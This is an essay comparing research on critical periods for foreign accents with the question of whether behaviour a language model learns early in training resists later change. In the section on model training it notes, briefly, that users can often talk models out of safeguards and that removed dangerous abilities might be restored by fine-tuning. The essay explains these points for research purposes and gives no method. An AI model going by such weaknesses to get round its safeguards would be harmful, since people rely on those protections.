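# Critical periods for accent and whether a model's early learning can be changed later

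## What is being compared: accents and the early training of models

A foreign accent is a way of pronouncing a language that its native speakers hear as non-native. Most people who start learning a second language as adults keep an accent for life, including many whose grammar and vocabulary are excellent. Children who move to a new country usually end up sounding like the children around them. One well-known explanation, the critical period hypothesis, is that people can fully acquire certain abilities, including native-like pronunciation, only during a limited stage of development.

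Developers of AI language models face a similar problem. A model learns most of what it knows in one long first stage of training, and its developers then try to change its behaviour in shorter stages. Some of those changes are easily undone. A few researchers have therefore asked whether behaviour learned early becomes hard to change, roughly as an accent seems to, and whether developers should teach the most important things at the start.

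### What an accent consists of

An accent is made up of timing, melody and sound categories. Timing includes the length of the puff of air after a "p", which is longer when English speakers say "pin" than when Italian speakers say an Italian "p". Melody is the rise and fall of pitch and the placing of stress. Speakers of every language also sort the continuous range of sounds a mouth can make into a small set of categories, which differs from language to language. *Assimilation of L2 vowels to L1 phonemes governs L2 learning in adulthood*, a study of students in southern Italy, counts five stressed vowels in their regional Italian and eleven in British English, excluding diphthongs.

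The tongue sits higher and further forward for the vowel in "sheep" than for the vowel in "ship", and the "sheep" vowel lasts longer. According to *Language exposure, input diversity and receptive vocabulary affect stop and vowel perception*, the difference in quality, which comes from tongue position, matters most, and length is a secondary cue. Italian has only one vowel in that region. In *Perceiving Vowels in a Second Language*, Flege and MacKay (2004) tested Italian university students who had spent three months in Canada. The students had trouble telling pairs of English vowels apart because they often heard both vowels as the same Italian one. Someone who hears a single vowel tries to produce that vowel in both words, so "ship" comes out sounding like "sheep".

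Some pairs of sounds are harder to tell apart than others, and the listener's first language (L1) predicts which. Spanish listeners also struggle to tell "sheep" from "ship", but the vowel of "sheep" is a better example of their own /i/, and they can use that difference. "Cup" and "cap" are harder. *Phonetic accommodation in non-native directed speech supports L2 word learning and pronunciation* gives them as a pair whose vowels both fall within the single Spanish /a/. So an accent comes from applying categories that worked well for the L1 to a second language (L2) that divides sounds differently, and not only from a failure to learn.

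Researchers usually measure an accent by asking native listeners to judge it, and the listeners need very little speech to do so. Scovel (1969), in *Foreign Accents, Language Acquisition, and Cerebral Dominance*, played recordings of ten speakers, each saying one short greeting twice, to 117 American junior high school students. Five speakers were native and five were foreigners with an excellent command of English syntax. The students told the two groups apart with 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Most of their mistakes were about a British-born man who had lived in Boston for ten years and his wife, a New Englander who had lived in Britain.

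### From Penfield to Scovel

In 1959 the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and Lamar Roberts wrote that for learning languages the brain becomes "progressively stiff and rigid after the age of nine". Pallier quotes this line in *Age Effects in Language Acquisition and Attrition* as an early statement of the idea of a critical period. Penfield had watched children lose their speech after damage to the left side of the brain and recover it after about a year. He thought the speech centre could no longer move to the other side after the age of ten or twelve.

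In 1967, Eric Lenneberg proposed a window for acquiring language that opens at around two and closes at puberty. He tied it to lateralization, the process by which one half of the brain (usually the left) takes over language. His evidence came mostly from first-language learning in children who had brain injuries, were deaf, or had grown up in isolation. He made only a few remarks about second languages. Bialystok and Kroll (2017) recount in *The Neurobiology of Language* that he accepted that a person can learn a foreign language at forty. But he thought that "automatic acquisition from mere exposure" disappears after puberty and that a foreign accent becomes almost inevitable.

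Scovel took up the remark about accents and limited the hypothesis to them. He observed that adults often outdo children at vocabulary and syntax but still keep their accents. His example was the novelist Joseph Conrad, who learned English at eighteen and wrote prose that needed almost no grammatical correction, but whose accent was too strong for public lecturing. Scovel did not think teaching methods could explain this, since children lose their accents even when they learn in classrooms and adults keep theirs even when they learn informally. He also rejected interference from the first language as an explanation, because children overcome it and because it should affect an adult's syntax as much as the sounds. He therefore looked to the brain. Lenneberg had placed both firm lateralization and the appearance of foreign accents at ages eleven to fourteen, which Scovel thought was too great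 a coincidence to neglect. His "tentative guess" was that only pronunciation suffers because speech sounds depend directly on motor activity, while words and grammar do not.

The argument has weaknesses. Two things happening at the same age is weak evidence that one causes the other. The case against interference assumes that a six-year-old's first language is as strong an obstacle as a thirty-year-old's, though the older speaker has had twenty-four more years of practice in it. Scovel also allowed that, with enough exposure, an adult can learn a second dialect, or possibly a closely related language, without an accent. He then suggested defining a dialect as "the second language an adult can learn to speak without a foreign accent". Under that definition, no adult could be a counterexample, because any second language an adult learned to speak without an accent would count as a dialect.

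Later evidence has weakened the lateralization explanation. Pallier describes brain scans of three-month-old infants that already show a stronger response to speech on the left side. He takes them to refute Lenneberg's view that the two halves of the brain start out equal and slowly diverge, though he adds that data on infants are scarce. The observation about accents has outlasted this explanation, and so has disagreement about when the critical period ends. Vanhove (2013), in *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*, found proposed closing ages of 12, 15, 16 and 18 years, and one as early as twelve months for the sound system.

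### Critical periods and sensitive periods

Knudsen (2004), in *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior*, uses "sensitive period" for any limited stage in which experience affects the brain unusually strongly, and keeps "critical period" for cases with irreversible results. *Prenatal influences on postnatal neuroplasticity* distinguishes the two by how much plasticity remains afterwards. Plasticity is how readily a brain (or a network) can still learn something new. Hardly any remains after a critical period, while enough remains after a sensitive period for learning to continue.

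Researchers use the terms inconsistently. *Shifting Developmental Trajectories During Critical Periods of Brain Formation* finds no scientific consensus on the distinction, and Birdsong (2018), in *Plasticity, Variability and Age in Second Language Acquisition and Bilingualism*, uses "critical period" for both. The difference matters for accents because the strict version says that late starters cannot fully succeed, while the looser one says only that they succeed less often. It also affects what the data must look like. If results get steadily worse with the age at which people start, that is an age effect without a boundary. Vanhove quotes Robert DeKeyser, a leading supporter of the hypothesis, as saying that a steady decline across the lifespan "is not evidence for a critical period". The curve has to bend at some age, after which the decline is much gentler or clearly has other causes.

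### How a language model is trained

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine these probabilities. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless.

Training improves them in small steps. The training program takes a batch of real text and computes a loss, which for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* was 0.25, the loss is about 1.39 (using natural logarithms); if it was 0.5, about 0.69. The program then works out the gradient, a list of how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

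new weight = old weight − η × gradient

The factor η is the learning rate. Developers usually raise it quickly at the beginning and then lower it as training proceeds, so a batch of text near the end moves the weights less than it would have earlier. A network can thus become slower to change with "age", but developers control the learning rate and can raise it again.

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts text from an enormous collection. The last part of pretraining, when developers lower the learning rate and change the mix of data, is called midtraining. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it on example conversations and often also by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Pretraining is by far the longest stage. For *Synthetic Persona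 Pretraining* (2026), for example, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues pretrained their larger model on 500 billion tokens and post-trained it on 300,000 short exchanges.

Fine-tuning is any further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of data. Unlearning is further training meant to remove something, such as knowledge of how to make a poison. One simple method reverses the sign of the update on the unwanted text, which makes that text less probable, and trains normally on other text to protect the rest of what the model has learned.

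A model's early learning needs protecting because the same weights store everything the model has learned. A network that trains only on new data can lose earlier abilities very fast, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The standard remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old data back in. Networks therefore seem to have the opposite problem from Conrad's, since their early learning is easily lost.

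### Raising a model like a child

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) make the fullest comparison with childhood in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, an essay later published in *Communications of the ACM*. They object to the usual practice of building a capable model first and adding values afterwards. They argue that a model picks up most of its patterns of reasoning during pretraining, along with whatever values the raw text contains. Post-training changes these only superficially, they say, which is why users can often talk a model out of its safeguards and why even well-meant fine-tuning can damage them.

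They propose using existing models to rewrite the pretraining text. *Moby Dick* would appear as part of a first-person account that begins "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*". Facts would appear in remembered lessons, such as a grandfather explaining forestry and stewardship together, and the model would take part in scripted conversations as a pupil or a relative. The material would progress from simple to difficult, whereas developers now shuffle it, and would include the chosen values from the first token. They warn that by the time post-training begins, "the window for deep, robust alignment may already have closed" (alignment meaning the fit between a model's behaviour and human values).

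That sentence is effectively a critical-period claim, and the essay contains no experiment to support it. Aydin and colleagues cite a theoretical paper on the limits of alignment to support their claim about the window. They acknowledge the danger of treating models as people, but respond in a footnote that humans are the only examples we have of aligning a generally intelligent organism. This is a fair reason to look at childhood for ideas, but it gives no reason to expect a network to learn on the same timetable.

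Minder and colleagues tested the proposal by training models on a chosen set of values either from the start of pretraining or only near its end. They suggest that timing effects in training "might resemble critical periods in vision", rather than in accent. Aydin, Ashton Anderson and Robert West are authors of both papers, so the two are not independent.

The comparison with accents is an analogy that still needs testing, not an established theory. The work that sounds closest to it, *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (2026), subtitled "a critical-period exploration", trained a small two-layer model on English and then on German or Finnish, once per condition, with 2,490 sentences per language. It did not vary when the second language began, and it states that its results therefore do not bear directly on critical periods in people.

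### Four questions inside one phrase

The idea that a learning window closes combines several claims. Some of them can be true while others are false, so a case that supports one may not be evidence for or against the rest.

Researchers who study second languages judge whether late learning is worse by the level a learner finally reaches. Late learning would not look worse on speed alone, because adults progress faster than children in the early stages, as Vanhove notes. The final level is also an imperfect measure, since it depends on how long and how hard someone has practised as well as on how well a brain of that age can learn. With a neural network, by contrast, a researcher can supply the same data early or late in training and compare the finished models.

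Entrenchment is the resistance of early learning to replacement. Poor late learning is not enough to show it, because a learner could struggle to pick up new sounds and still forget the old ones quickly. Entrenchment also does not require a biologically timed loss of plasticity, since practice alone might produce it.

A person or a model may keep a measurable remnant of a replaced habit even when ordinary behaviour shows no sign of it. One symptom is savings, which means relearning the forgotten thing faster than a beginner learns it. Savings would be a problem for a developer who has removed a dangerous ability from a model, because anyone able to fine-tune the model might restore the ability with little training.

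Late learners may fall short because the brain's capacity to learn declines on a biological schedule (the maturational account), or because they hear and use less of the language and hear poorer examples of it (the input account). Timing and exposure are hard to separate in people, because somebody who emigrates at five will usually get more years of the new language, more schooling in it and more native-speaking friends than somebody who emigrates at twenty-five. The same problem arises in training a model, because a behaviour that developers teach from the first token will often get more examples than one they add at the end, unless they match the number of examples.

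The goals of late learning also differ. An Italian who learns English at thirty is adding a language, and nobody counts it as a failure that they still speak Italian, perhaps every day. A developer who fine-tunes a model to stop it from explaining how to make a nerve agent usually wants the old behaviour gone, and no longer trains the model on the text that taught it. An immigrant's accent is therefore good evidence about the limits of late learning, but much weaker evidence about whether early learning can be removed. Children adopted abroad who never hear their first language again are a closer match for removal, as are adults who try to replace one accent of their native language with another. But most of the argument about timing and exposure has been about immigrants, who are far more numerous and arrive at every age.

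## Immigrants in Canada and the United States: age or exposure?

Much of what researchers know about age and accent comes from Italian immigrants in Ottawa. In 1995 Flege, Munro and MacKay reported on 240 of them, who had arrived in Canada between the ages of 2 and 23 and lived in Ottawa for decades. None had taken English classes before emigrating, so their age of arrival is a reasonable stand-in for the age at which they began to learn English. All still spoke Italian, especially at home, with close friends and at church events.

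The researchers played each person recorded sentences and had them repeat each one after a delay, since people who repeat a sentence at once may just be mimicking it. Ten native speakers of Canadian English then rated these recordings, mixed with recordings of native speakers, from 1 for the strongest accent to 256 for no accent. Each listener rated five sentences per speaker three times, and the speaker's score is the average of those 150 ratings.

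*A Non-critical Period for Second-language Learning* (Flege, 2019) divides the 240 people into 20 groups of 12 by age of arrival. Groups that arrived later tended to have stronger accents. Their average ratings decline in nearly a straight line as age of arrival increases, with a small extra drop at 11.7 years. Age of arrival explains 94% of the variance in these averages.

Flege thinks exposure could explain this pattern, whereas many people would take it as proof that the capacity to learn new sounds fades as the brain matures, with a critical period ending at the small step near 12. He argues that age of arrival largely determines what sort of contact people have with English for the rest of their lives. Italians who came before the age of about 15 went to English-speaking schools, where they learned from native-speaking teachers and classmates, made lasting friends and sometimes met their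 future spouse. Most of those who came later had little or no Canadian schooling, and they still used English less decades afterwards. To show that exposure predicts accents about as well as age does, Flege combined each person's age, years in Canada and own estimate of how much English they used into a measure he calls "Percent English Heard in Life", which explains 92% of the variance in the group averages.

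### Averages and individuals

Both figures describe averages of 12 people, which are much easier to predict than a single person. People who arrived at the same age still differ in things like their ear for sounds, their jobs and their marriages. Averaging 12 people cancels out most of these differences, cutting the variance they cause to a twelfth. Suppose age of arrival accounts for 94 parts in 100 of the variance between averages, and individual differences account for the other 6. Between single people, those differences would amount to 12 × 6 = 72 parts. As a rough estimate, age of arrival would then explain 94 ÷ (94 + 72), or about 57%, of the variance between individuals. That is still a strong effect, but other causes would account for much of the variance.

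The 92% has a further problem. The obvious way to combine Flege's three ingredients is

percent English heard = (years in Canada ÷ age at testing) × percent use of English

Someone tested at 50 who arrived at 5 and uses English 90% of the time would score 45/50 × 90 = 81%. Someone of the same age who arrived at 20 and uses English 70% of the time would score 30/50 × 70 = 42%. Years in Canada equal age at testing minus age of arrival, so the earlier arrival would have scored higher even if both had used English equally. Because the exposure measure partly depends on age of arrival, a near tie between the two is unsurprising. The group averages from Ottawa are compatible with either explanation.

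### Accents that a fixed cutoff does not explain

Better evidence comes from comparisons within one age group. If Lenneberg's version of the hypothesis is right, people who immigrate as small children should have no foreign accent. In 1997 Flege, Frieda and Nozawa tested this with 40 of the Ottawa Italians, who had arrived at an average age of 5.8 and had lived in Canada for an average of 34 years. Half of them spoke Italian about 3% of the time and the other half 36%, but the two groups had arrived at practically the same age. Listeners in Ontario and Alabama judged whether an Italian or a native English speaker had "definitely" or "probably" spoken each sentence. Both groups had a detectable accent, and it was stronger in the people who spoke Italian more often. Flege later singled out the 12 with the worst pronunciation, whom listeners had usually judged to be definitely Italian even though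 they had spoken mainly English for three decades.

A cutoff at puberty also does not predict the differences among late arrivals. Flege and MacKay compared three groups of 20 Italians who had arrived at average ages of 10, 18 and 26. Those who came at 26 had stronger accents than those who came at 18, although both groups arrived after puberty.

The difference between men and women is even harder to explain by biology. Among Italians who arrived between about 4 and 12, women had milder accents than men, which is the usual finding, but among those who arrived between 15 and 23, women had stronger accents. Flege attributes the reversal to how people spent their first years in Canada. The men generally went out to work and picked up English from native speakers as well as from other Italians. The women usually stayed at home, and the first English they heard regularly was probably the accented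 English of male relatives. The immigrants' own recollections fit this account. Women who arrived late said they had needed about 29 months to speak English comfortably and men about 16, while among early arrivals the two sexes had needed about the same time. Flege's account is a reconstruction, since nobody recorded the English these immigrants heard, but a biological explanation would require age to affect accent differently in men and women.

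Flege's group later recruited 72 Italian immigrants in Ottawa to separate the effects of age and language use. Half had arrived at about age 7 and half at about 20, and within each half some rarely spoke Italian while others spoke it roughly half the time. Whatever their age of arrival, those who rarely spoke Italian had milder accents and did better in tests of English vowels and consonants. In one test, participants listened for mistakes in other immigrants' English, such as "difficult" pronounced with the vowel of "sheep". Early arrivals who still spoke a lot of Italian did no better on this test than late arrivals who spoke little of it. Age and language use each explained about 16% of the variance in scores, leaving two thirds unexplained.

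Immigrants' pronunciation can also keep changing long after they settle. Researchers measured the length of the puff of air after English consonants such as "p" in 150 Italian immigrants, then again about ten years later. The ranking of the speakers changed little overall. But 20 speakers had lengthened the puff by an average of 18 thousandths of a second, towards the English norm, and reported using more English than before. Another 20 had shortened it by the same average amount and reported using less English.

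None of these studies assigned anyone to speak more or less Italian, so the cause could run the other way. An immigrant who finds English pronunciation hard, or who dislikes being taken for a foreigner, may prefer the company of other Italians. The mechanism is also unclear. Speaking Italian might strengthen a foreign accent in English only by reducing the time spent on English, as the input account proposes. In Flege's own theory, the sounds of a bilingual's two languages also share one mental space and influence each other.

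Accent ratings of Korean immigrants to the United States provide some support for the idea of a shared space. Native listeners rated their speech in both languages. People who had arrived as children had milder accents in English than in Korean, and people who had arrived later had the reverse. Acquiring a good English accent seems to have made the early arrivals' Korean pronunciation somewhat worse. If so, age of arrival could matter because it reflects how firmly the first language is established when the second begins. Practice would have entrenched the first language, which could happen even to people who hear plenty of English.

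### Accent and grammar in the same 240 Koreans

Flege, Yeni-Komshian and Liu (1999), in *Age Constraints on Second-Language Acquisition*, tested 240 Korean immigrants on both accent and grammar, which few researchers had done with the same people. They had arrived in the United States between the ages of 1 and 23 and had lived there for 15 years on average. Most were current or former students or staff of the University of Maryland, so they were better educated than most immigrants. Ten listeners rated their accents on a scale from 1 to 9. For grammar, the Koreans judged 144 sentences, half of which contained a mistake, such as "The boy is helping the man build house".

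Native-like accents were much rarer than native-like grammar. Of the 240 immigrants, 18 came within two standard deviations of the native speakers' average for accent, and 76 did for grammar. Even the group that had arrived at about age three had a measurable accent, though many of them had heard little English before they started school.

The accent curve had no break at 12 or 15. It was nearly straight for arrivals between 5 and 15, then became somewhat flatter. Among people who arrived before 12, the correlation between age of arrival and accent rating was −0.62, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect decline. Among those who arrived after 12, it was −0.50. If a critical period had ended at 12, arriving at 14 rather than 22 should have made little difference in this second group.

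The trend in grammar scores did change slightly at an arrival age of about 12. People who had arrived after that age were more likely to accept many ungrammatical sentences. To find out whether age itself was responsible, Flege and colleagues compared two groups of 20 people who had arrived at average ages of 9.7 and 16.6 but had spent equally long in American schools and universities, about 10.8 years. Their grammar scores were almost identical, at 84.0% and 83.5%. The scores of two other groups with the same ages of arrival, chosen without regard to schooling, differed clearly. How much people used English mattered too, but only for patterns that speakers have to learn word by word, such as which verbs need a preposition ("laughed at the clown"). For general rules, such as adding "-ed" to form the past tense, heavy and light users of English scored about the same.

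However, the matched late arrivals were unusual. Someone who arrives in the United States at sixteen and then spends almost eleven years in education has probably continued studying well past a first degree. These people may have had a talent for study or languages that would have raised their scores at any age.

Controlling for the same sort of background factors did not remove the effect of age of arrival on accent. Flege's 2019 argument for exposure relies on the grammar comparison, but the same study contains some of the better evidence that age itself matters for accent. The controls were years of schooling, years of residence and people's own estimates of how much they used each language. These could not account for the quality of the English people heard, so exposure might still explain part of the remaining age effect.

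### The case for a biological schedule

Besides the accent results from Maryland, supporters of the maturational account can cite evidence from grammar. DeKeyser studied 57 Hungarian immigrants around Pittsburgh who had all lived in the United States for at least ten years. On a grammar test, the scores of those who had arrived before 15 overlapped little with the scores of those who had arrived later. Length of residence made no difference. If late arrivals fall short because they lack exposure, those with thirty years of it should do better than those with ten. DeKeyser concluded that sometime between about 6 and 17 "everybody loses the mental equipment required" for learning a language's abstract patterns. The Koreans' grammar scores also stopped rising after about twelve years of residence.

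Patkowski reported a sharp drop in both accent and grammar at an age of arrival of about 15, with equally strong correlations for the two. Long proposed that the window for speech closes earlier than the one for grammar. If so, an Italian child who reached Ottawa at six may have arrived when the window for sounds was already closing, and we would expect a slight accent. Abrahamsson and Hyltenstam question the standard used to judge whether late learners have succeeded. They argue that some who pass as native in ordinary conversation are not native-like when researchers examine their speech and grammar closely.

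The maturational account can also explain much of the evidence about language use. Exposure can still matter under this account, but the same exposure achieves less in an adult. And if adults find a new sound system harder to learn, they will tend to avoid situations in which they need it, so their low exposure would be partly a result of age.

Flege replies to DeKeyser that years of residence are a poor measure of exposure. Two Hungarians with twenty years in Pittsburgh might have lived very differently, one married to an American and the other working and socialising among Hungarians. DeKeyser did not ask how much English his participants used, or with whom. Flege's objection weakens the argument based on length of residence, but it explains the gap between early and late arrivals only if late arrivals as a group had much less contact with native speakers, as they did in Ottawa and Maryland.

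School lessons are another test, because they can begin early without immersion. Caldwell-Harris and MacWhinney (2023), in *Age effects in second language acquisition*, point to European programmes in which children who took a foreign language from 8 to 14 ended up no better than children who took it from 11 to 14. Starting young is evidently not enough by itself. A supporter of the maturational account could reply that children learn by absorbing large amounts of speech, which a few lessons a week cannot provide. On both accounts, then, young children need a great deal of input, and the disagreement is over what adults could do with it.

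### Three numbers that cannot vary separately

Part of the difficulty is arithmetical. For every immigrant,

age at testing = age of arrival + length of residence

Age at testing equals age at arrival plus years of residence, so when researchers hold one of the three fixed, the other two still vary together. If they test everyone at 40, people who arrived at 5 have had 35 years in the country and people who arrived at 25 have had 15. If they instead compare only people with 30 years of residence, the early arrivals are 35 years old and the late arrivals are 55, and a 55-year-old may do worse on a demanding test for reasons unrelated to language.

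Statistical adjustment does not remove the problem if the effects are linear. Suppose one analyst finds that scores fall by 2 points for every extra year of age at arrival and rise by 1 point for every year of residence. Since residence is age at testing minus age at arrival, another analyst can describe the same scores as falling by 3 points per year of age at arrival and rising by 1 point per year of age at testing. The first analyst would attribute the 1-point rise to experience with the language and the second to being older, yet both formulas predict the same score for everyone. Testing more people would not show which explanation is right. Researchers need a nonlinear effect or information from outside the data, such as direct records of exposure.

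A recent Canadian dataset covers 1,992 immigrants who arrived between the ages of 15 and 50 and took Canada's standard tests of speaking and listening. People who were older on arrival scored lower across this range, which fits poorly with a critical period that ends permanently in the teens. But they had been in Canada for only five years on average, so their age at arrival closely tracked their age at testing. The results therefore don't separate the effect of starting late from the effect of being older when tested. Five years is also rather short for judging the level someone will finally reach, and the tests measured general proficiency, of which accent is only a part.

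### Looking for the bend

A critical period should produce a curve that bends at a definite age, which would be harder to explain by exposure alone. The best-known evidence for such a bend concerns grammar. In 1989 Johnson and Newport tested 46 Korean and Chinese immigrants with sentences much like those later used in Maryland. Among people who had arrived between the ages of 3 and 15, scores fell steeply with age of arrival (a correlation of −0.87). Among the 23 who had arrived later, the correlation was only −0.16.

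But with so few late arrivals, the lack of a correlation may have been due to chance. Hakuta and Bialystok pointed out that if the dividing line is moved from 15 to 20, the scores decline on both sides of it. *On the Evidence for Maturational Constraints in Second-Language Acquisition* (Birdsong and Molis, 2001) repeated the experiment with the original materials and 61 native speakers of Spanish. Their scores kept falling with age of arrival after the supposed end of the critical period, and a few late learners performed like native speakers.

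Researchers still disagree, even with larger samples. Hakuta and colleagues (2003) analysed immigrants' ratings of their own English in the 1990 United States census, covering about two million Spanish speakers and 320,000 Chinese speakers. Proficiency fell gradually with age of arrival from 5 to 60, with no bend at 12, 15 or any other age. They attributed the decline to ordinary ageing. However, the census asked about English only if people still used their first language at home, which excluded many of the most successful learners. The ratings also had only four levels and were not specifically about accent.

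Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018) collected results from an online grammar quiz. Their sample included about 45,000 people who had learned English by living among its speakers, 267,000 who had learned it mostly elsewhere, and 246,000 native speakers. They tried to estimate how quickly people of each age were still learning and how good they eventually became. They concluded that the ability to learn grammar drops sharply at 17.4 years. But to reach a native level, people had to start by 10 or 12, because a grammar takes so long to learn fully that later starters run out of time before the drop. The end of the critical period can therefore mean either the last age at which people learn quickly or the last age at which they can start and still reach a native level.

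Flege objects that the quiz was entirely written, that its users were volunteers who probably liked languages, and that the researchers had no detailed information about how often or with whom people used English. Many people also leave school at 17 or 18, and their exposure to English may change as abruptly then as anything in their brains. Van der Slik and colleagues later reanalysed the data and argued that the decline is steadier and differs between types of learner. Neither analysis includes pronunciation, so the age of 17.4 is not direct evidence of when accents become hard to avoid.

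Evidence of a bend in pronunciation is scarcer. *Revisiting the role of age in second language speech acquisition* reports on 100 Korean learners' ability to hear and produce two vowels that Korean lacks. Age of arrival in Canada predicted both abilities up to a breakpoint between 17.0 and 25.5 years, but not after it. The maturational account requires a bend like this, but this one comes well after puberty. Two vowels are also only a small part of an accent. The result may still be consistent with Flege and MacKay's finding that Italians who arrived at 26 had stronger accents than those who arrived at 18, because the breakpoint could be near the upper end of the range.

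### Could any result count against it?

The subtitle of *The Critical Period Hypothesis for L2 Acquisition*, "An Unfalsifiable Embarrassment?", suggests that the hypothesis may be impossible to disprove, and there is some truth to this. Supporters do not agree on the age at which the period closes. If scores decline in a straight line, supporters can recast the hypothesis as one about a sensitive period, which such a decline would not disprove, as Flege and colleagues themselves acknowledge. If a late learner sounds native, closer testing may still find traces of a foreign accent. An early learner who does not sound native can also be explained, because the window for sounds may have begun to close sooner than anyone thought.

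Some versions of the hypothesis can still be falsified, and the evidence counts against the one that places the cutoff at puberty. Lenneberg claimed that accents appear after puberty. If this means that young children escape them, it does not fit Italians who reached Canada at six and still sounded Italian at forty. The idea that everyone is equally handicapped after puberty does not fit the difference between people who arrived at 18 and those who arrived at 26. A gradual biological decline that starts early in childhood is consistent with these results, but it is much harder to test with immigrants, because people who arrive later also tend to have less exposure to English.

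The input account can also be adjusted to explain results that don't fit it. After the vowel test in which age and language use left two thirds of the variance unexplained, Flege suspected that the missing factor was the quality of the English people had heard. He suggested that those who used English most were the most likely to have heard it from other Italians, in mixed company. Earlier in the same chapter he had suggested the opposite, that people who spoke more Italian heard more Italian-accented English. Either could be true, but unless someone measures the quality of the English people hear, it can be used to explain both good and bad results.

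Flege proposes measuring exposure. He would ask immigrants how much they use each language in a long list of settings, and use newer technology to record what they hear. He would also choose participants by their exposure instead of their age of arrival. Adults who arrived at 25 and then lived almost entirely among native speakers would be especially informative. If they still had strong accents after twenty years, a lack of good input would be a poor explanation.

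## Adults who change their accent

A woman researchers called Julie comes close to the kind of person Flege would like to study. She started learning Arabic in her early twenties, took no lessons, married an Egyptian and lived in Cairo for 26 years. For a study published in 1994, Ioup and colleagues recorded her explaining a favourite recipe and played the tape to 13 teachers of Arabic, along with recordings of three native speakers and two foreigners with noticeable accents. *Can Advanced Learners of Spanish Achieve Native-like Pronunciation* (Morris, 1998) reports that eight of the 13 took Julie for a native speaker. Six said the same of Laura, who had started Arabic at university at about the same age.

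So an adult can convince most expert listeners, though Julie did not convince five of the 13. Her case cannot show how common this is. Scovel later conceded that perhaps one learner in a thousand might escape the critical period for accent.

### Late learners who sound native

In *Age and Ultimate Attainment in the Pronunciation of a Foreign Language*, Bongaerts, van Summeren and colleagues (1997) selected 11 Dutch speakers with excellent English who had begun to study it at secondary school. Most of them taught English at universities or teacher training colleges. Each read six sentences aloud, as did 10 native English speakers and 20 Dutch people of mixed ability in English. Thirteen British listeners rated the recordings from 1 (a very strong accent) to 5 (no accent). The native speakers' median score was 4.84 and the excellent learners' was 4.61.

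Morris reports that five of the 11 counted as native-like, and that three of those five scored high on every sentence. Van Heuven (2017), in *Perception of English and Dutch checked vowels by early and late bilinguals*, counts seven who did at least as well as some native speakers. That criterion is easier to meet, because a single low-scoring native speaker lowers the threshold. On either count, several people who started learning English in their teens sounded like native speakers, at least for the length of a sentence.

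Reading aloud probably helped the learners. Abrahamsson and Bylund (2021), in *Ligger »nästan inföddlikhet» i tvåspråkighetens natur?*, report that Bongaerts was asked directly why his team had used short rehearsed sentences. He said that most participants had a noticeable accent in ordinary connected speech and kept making grammar and vocabulary mistakes, which might have influenced the listeners. Using rehearsed sentences was a sensible precaution in a study of pronunciation, but it meant the listeners heard the learners at their best. Dutch is also closely related to English, and Scovel had already made an exception for closely related languages.

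Rehearsed speech is better evidence of which sounds an adult can physically produce. In 1978 Neufeld gave English-speaking students in Ottawa 18 hours of videotaped training in the sounds of Japanese and Chinese, without teaching them what any of the phrases meant. Three Japanese listeners rated nine of the students as unmistakably native, and Chinese listeners did the same for eight. The students could not speak either language, but they could evidently still learn the movements. This counts against Scovel's guess that accents persist because speech sounds depend directly on motor activity.

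### Ten tests in Stockholm

In a 2009 study, Abrahamsson and Hyltenstam looked for people whose spontaneous speech sounded native. They began with 195 volunteers who had started learning Swedish between the ages of 1 and 47 and thought they might pass for native speakers. Ten native speakers with no training in linguistics listened to 20 to 30 seconds of natural speech from each volunteer, mixed with clips of 20 other native speakers, and judged whether Swedish was each speaker's mother tongue.

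The researchers then selected 41 people whom at least six of the ten listeners had taken for native speakers. All had Spanish as their first language; 31 had started Swedish by the age of 11 and ten between 13 and 19 (Bylund, Hyltenstam and Abrahamsson, 2020, *Age of acquisition*). They took tests that gave ten measures of pronunciation, grammar, vocabulary and the ability to understand words and sentences through noise. Fifteen native speakers took the same tests, and their scores set the native range.

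None of the late learners scored within the native range on all ten measures, and only a few of the early learners did. One analysis, of consonants alone, combined the length of the puff of air after "p", "t" and "k" with the point at which a listener stops hearing, say, "b" and starts hearing "p". On this combined measure, 16 of the 31 early learners fell within the native range, but no late learner did. Ten native listeners can thus miss a difference of a few thousandths of a second in consonant timing that is measurable in a recording.

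In *Second language ultimate attainment*, Hyltenstam (2018) calls such people near-native and the differences that tests detect "non-perceivable non-nativeness". He argues that several famous counterexamples to the critical period were near-native speakers whom researchers wrongly classed as native-like because their tests were too easy.

The late learners were also unusual people. In *The Robustness of Aptitude Effects in Near-Native Second Language Acquisition* (2008), Abrahamsson and Hyltenstam tested almost the same group, with one more late learner, for language talent. All the late learners scored above the average of the early learners and the native speakers. The two who had started latest, at 19 and 23, were an interpreter who used up to six languages a day and a teacher of Swedish with 25 years' experience. Abrahamsson and Hyltenstam conclude that rare talent lets a few adults compensate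 for a biological handicap. This makes their version of the critical period hypothesis harder to disprove, because even a late learner who passed every test would not refute it.

### Would another native speaker pass?

With only 15 native speakers setting the range, some other native speakers would fail too. Suppose a sixteenth takes one of the tests. Before anyone sees the scores, each of the 16 is equally likely to come last, so the newcomer has a 1 in 16 chance of falling below the range. If the ten measures were unrelated, the newcomer's chance of staying above the bottom of the range on all of them would be

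(15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

Nearly half of all native speakers would then fail. The true share is probably lower, because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Chance could explain why some early learners missed the standard, but it does not easily explain why all ten late learners did.

Birdsong and Vanhove (2016), in *Age of second language acquisition*, object that nobody has said where the testing should stop. Researchers can always give a learner who passes ten tests an eleventh, with finer measurements, until they find a difference. Birdsong and Vanhove also object that anyone who actively uses two languages differs a little from someone who uses one, because each language influences the other. Even people who grew up with both languages from birth can differ from monolinguals in their consonant timing. Late learners would then fall short of monolingual speakers whether or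 not a critical period exists, so the Stockholm result would not show which explanation is right.

Bylund and colleagues answered the second objection with a new experiment on 80 adult speakers of Swedish. Some had learned Swedish from birth and others had started between the ages of 3 and 8. Each group included both Spanish speakers and people who spoke no Spanish. The late starters who spoke no Spanish were adoptees who had lost it. If bilingualism were the cause, people who had spoken both languages from birth should have fallen short, and the adoptees should have done well. Instead, starting age consistently affected results across tests of pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary, while bilingualism had only limited effects.

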